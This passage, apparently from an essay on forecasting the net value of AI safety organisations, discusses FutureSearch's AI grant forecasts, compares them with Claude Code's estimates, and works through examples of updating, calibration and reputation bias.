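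One company, FutureSearch, has applied an AI forecaster directly to alignment organisations. Its *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* covers 18 AI safety proposals at three funding levels each, and the forecasts cost $57 in total. Because impact is hard to measure, FutureSearch forecasts uptake, meaning whether a named outsider will do something public by the end of 2028 that takes significant resources and relies on the project's work. For the interpretability group Timaeus, the forecast chance of uptake was 46% with no donation and 49% with the full $589,000 it wanted. For ControlAI, which campaigns for AI regulation, the chance rose from 39% to 70% with $1 million.

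None of these forecasts has resolved, and the claim that the system beats other AI agents comes from FutureSearch itself. FutureSearch also gave three of the proposals to another AI agent, Claude Code, with the same background information. For ControlAI without a donation, Claude Code estimated 55%, compared with 39% from FutureSearch's system, because it accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters. For the GPAI Policy Lab, it estimated 28%, compared with 11%, and it had found favourable evidence that FutureSearch's system missed. Gaps of 16 or 17 points are large for a question with a checkable answer, and a judge's opinion would be harder to forecast.

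The forecasts can still be useful as one step towards a verdict. Suppose uptake has a 40% chance, and a judge would say YES in 85% of cases with uptake and 60% of cases without it. The forecast for YES is then 70%. However, a judge of net effect should want to know about red flags even when they hardly affect the chance of uptake, and the company warns that its system spends little effort on those.

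### When to change the forecast

Suppose the forecaster learns of evidence that is three times as likely if the organisation is net good as if it isn't, and the judge will never see it. His belief that the organisation is net good rises from 60% to 82%. His forecast for YES rises from 75% to 80% with the lenient judge, and from 59% to 73% with the discerning one. If the judge will see the evidence too, he should also raise his estimates of how likely she is to say YES, both if the organisation is net good and if it isn't.

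Suppose instead he learns that the lenient judge has joined the organisation's board, and he raises her rates to 95% and 80%. His forecast rises to 89%, but his opinion of the organisation stays at 60%. A YES would now raise that opinion to only 64%.

He should revisit the forecast every few months, and whenever the judge publishes something relevant, a company adopts or drops the organisation's method, or the organisation changes what it does. He should also account for the time that has passed. If four of the five years pass without transformative AI, the chance that it arrives before the deadline falls from 25% to about 6%, assuming it is equally likely to arrive in each remaining year. The judge will then probably have to rely on indicators, where she is more lenient, so the value of a YES share in the example above rises from 71% to 74%.

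A forecast that never moves is therefore suspicious. The forecaster should write down in advance which events would change his mind and by how much. If two of them have happened and his number is the same, he has stopped paying attention. Moving too much is also a fault. For a well-calibrated forecaster who starts at probability p, the squares of all his changes, including the final jump to 0 or 1, add up to p(1 − p) on average. From 71%, that is about 0.21. Ten changes of 20 points add up to 0.40 even before the verdict. One case could be chance, but if this happens on most of his questions, he is reacting to noise.

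A forecaster may also be relying on the organisation's reputation. This is hard to spot, because reputation is a fair guide to what a judge will say. It becomes a mistake when he uses it to estimate the net effect, or assumes that the judge knows no more than he does. Reputation may have skewed the chemists' market. Its forecasts put Cambridge, Imperial, Oxford and Manchester at the top and gave Liverpool 2.85 out of 4, but Liverpool scored 3.50 and came second. Munafo and colleagues suggest that Imperial and Manchester may have entered more staff to win more funding, even though this lowered their rank, so fame isn't the only possible explanation. A forecaster can test himself by asking a colleague to summarise the evidence on several organisations without naming them, making forecasts from the summaries, and comparing these with the forecasts he made when he knew the names.

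If a forecaster is swayed by general optimism about AI, his forecasts for every organisation go up on the day a company releases an impressive model. Such a release should affect the verdict only by making transformative AI more likely within the window, or by testing something the organisation claimed. In the worked example, doubling the chance that transformative AI arrives to 50% lowers the value of a YES share from 71% to 67%, because the judge becomes more discerning. If his forecast rose by ten points instead, it probably reflected how he felt about AI.
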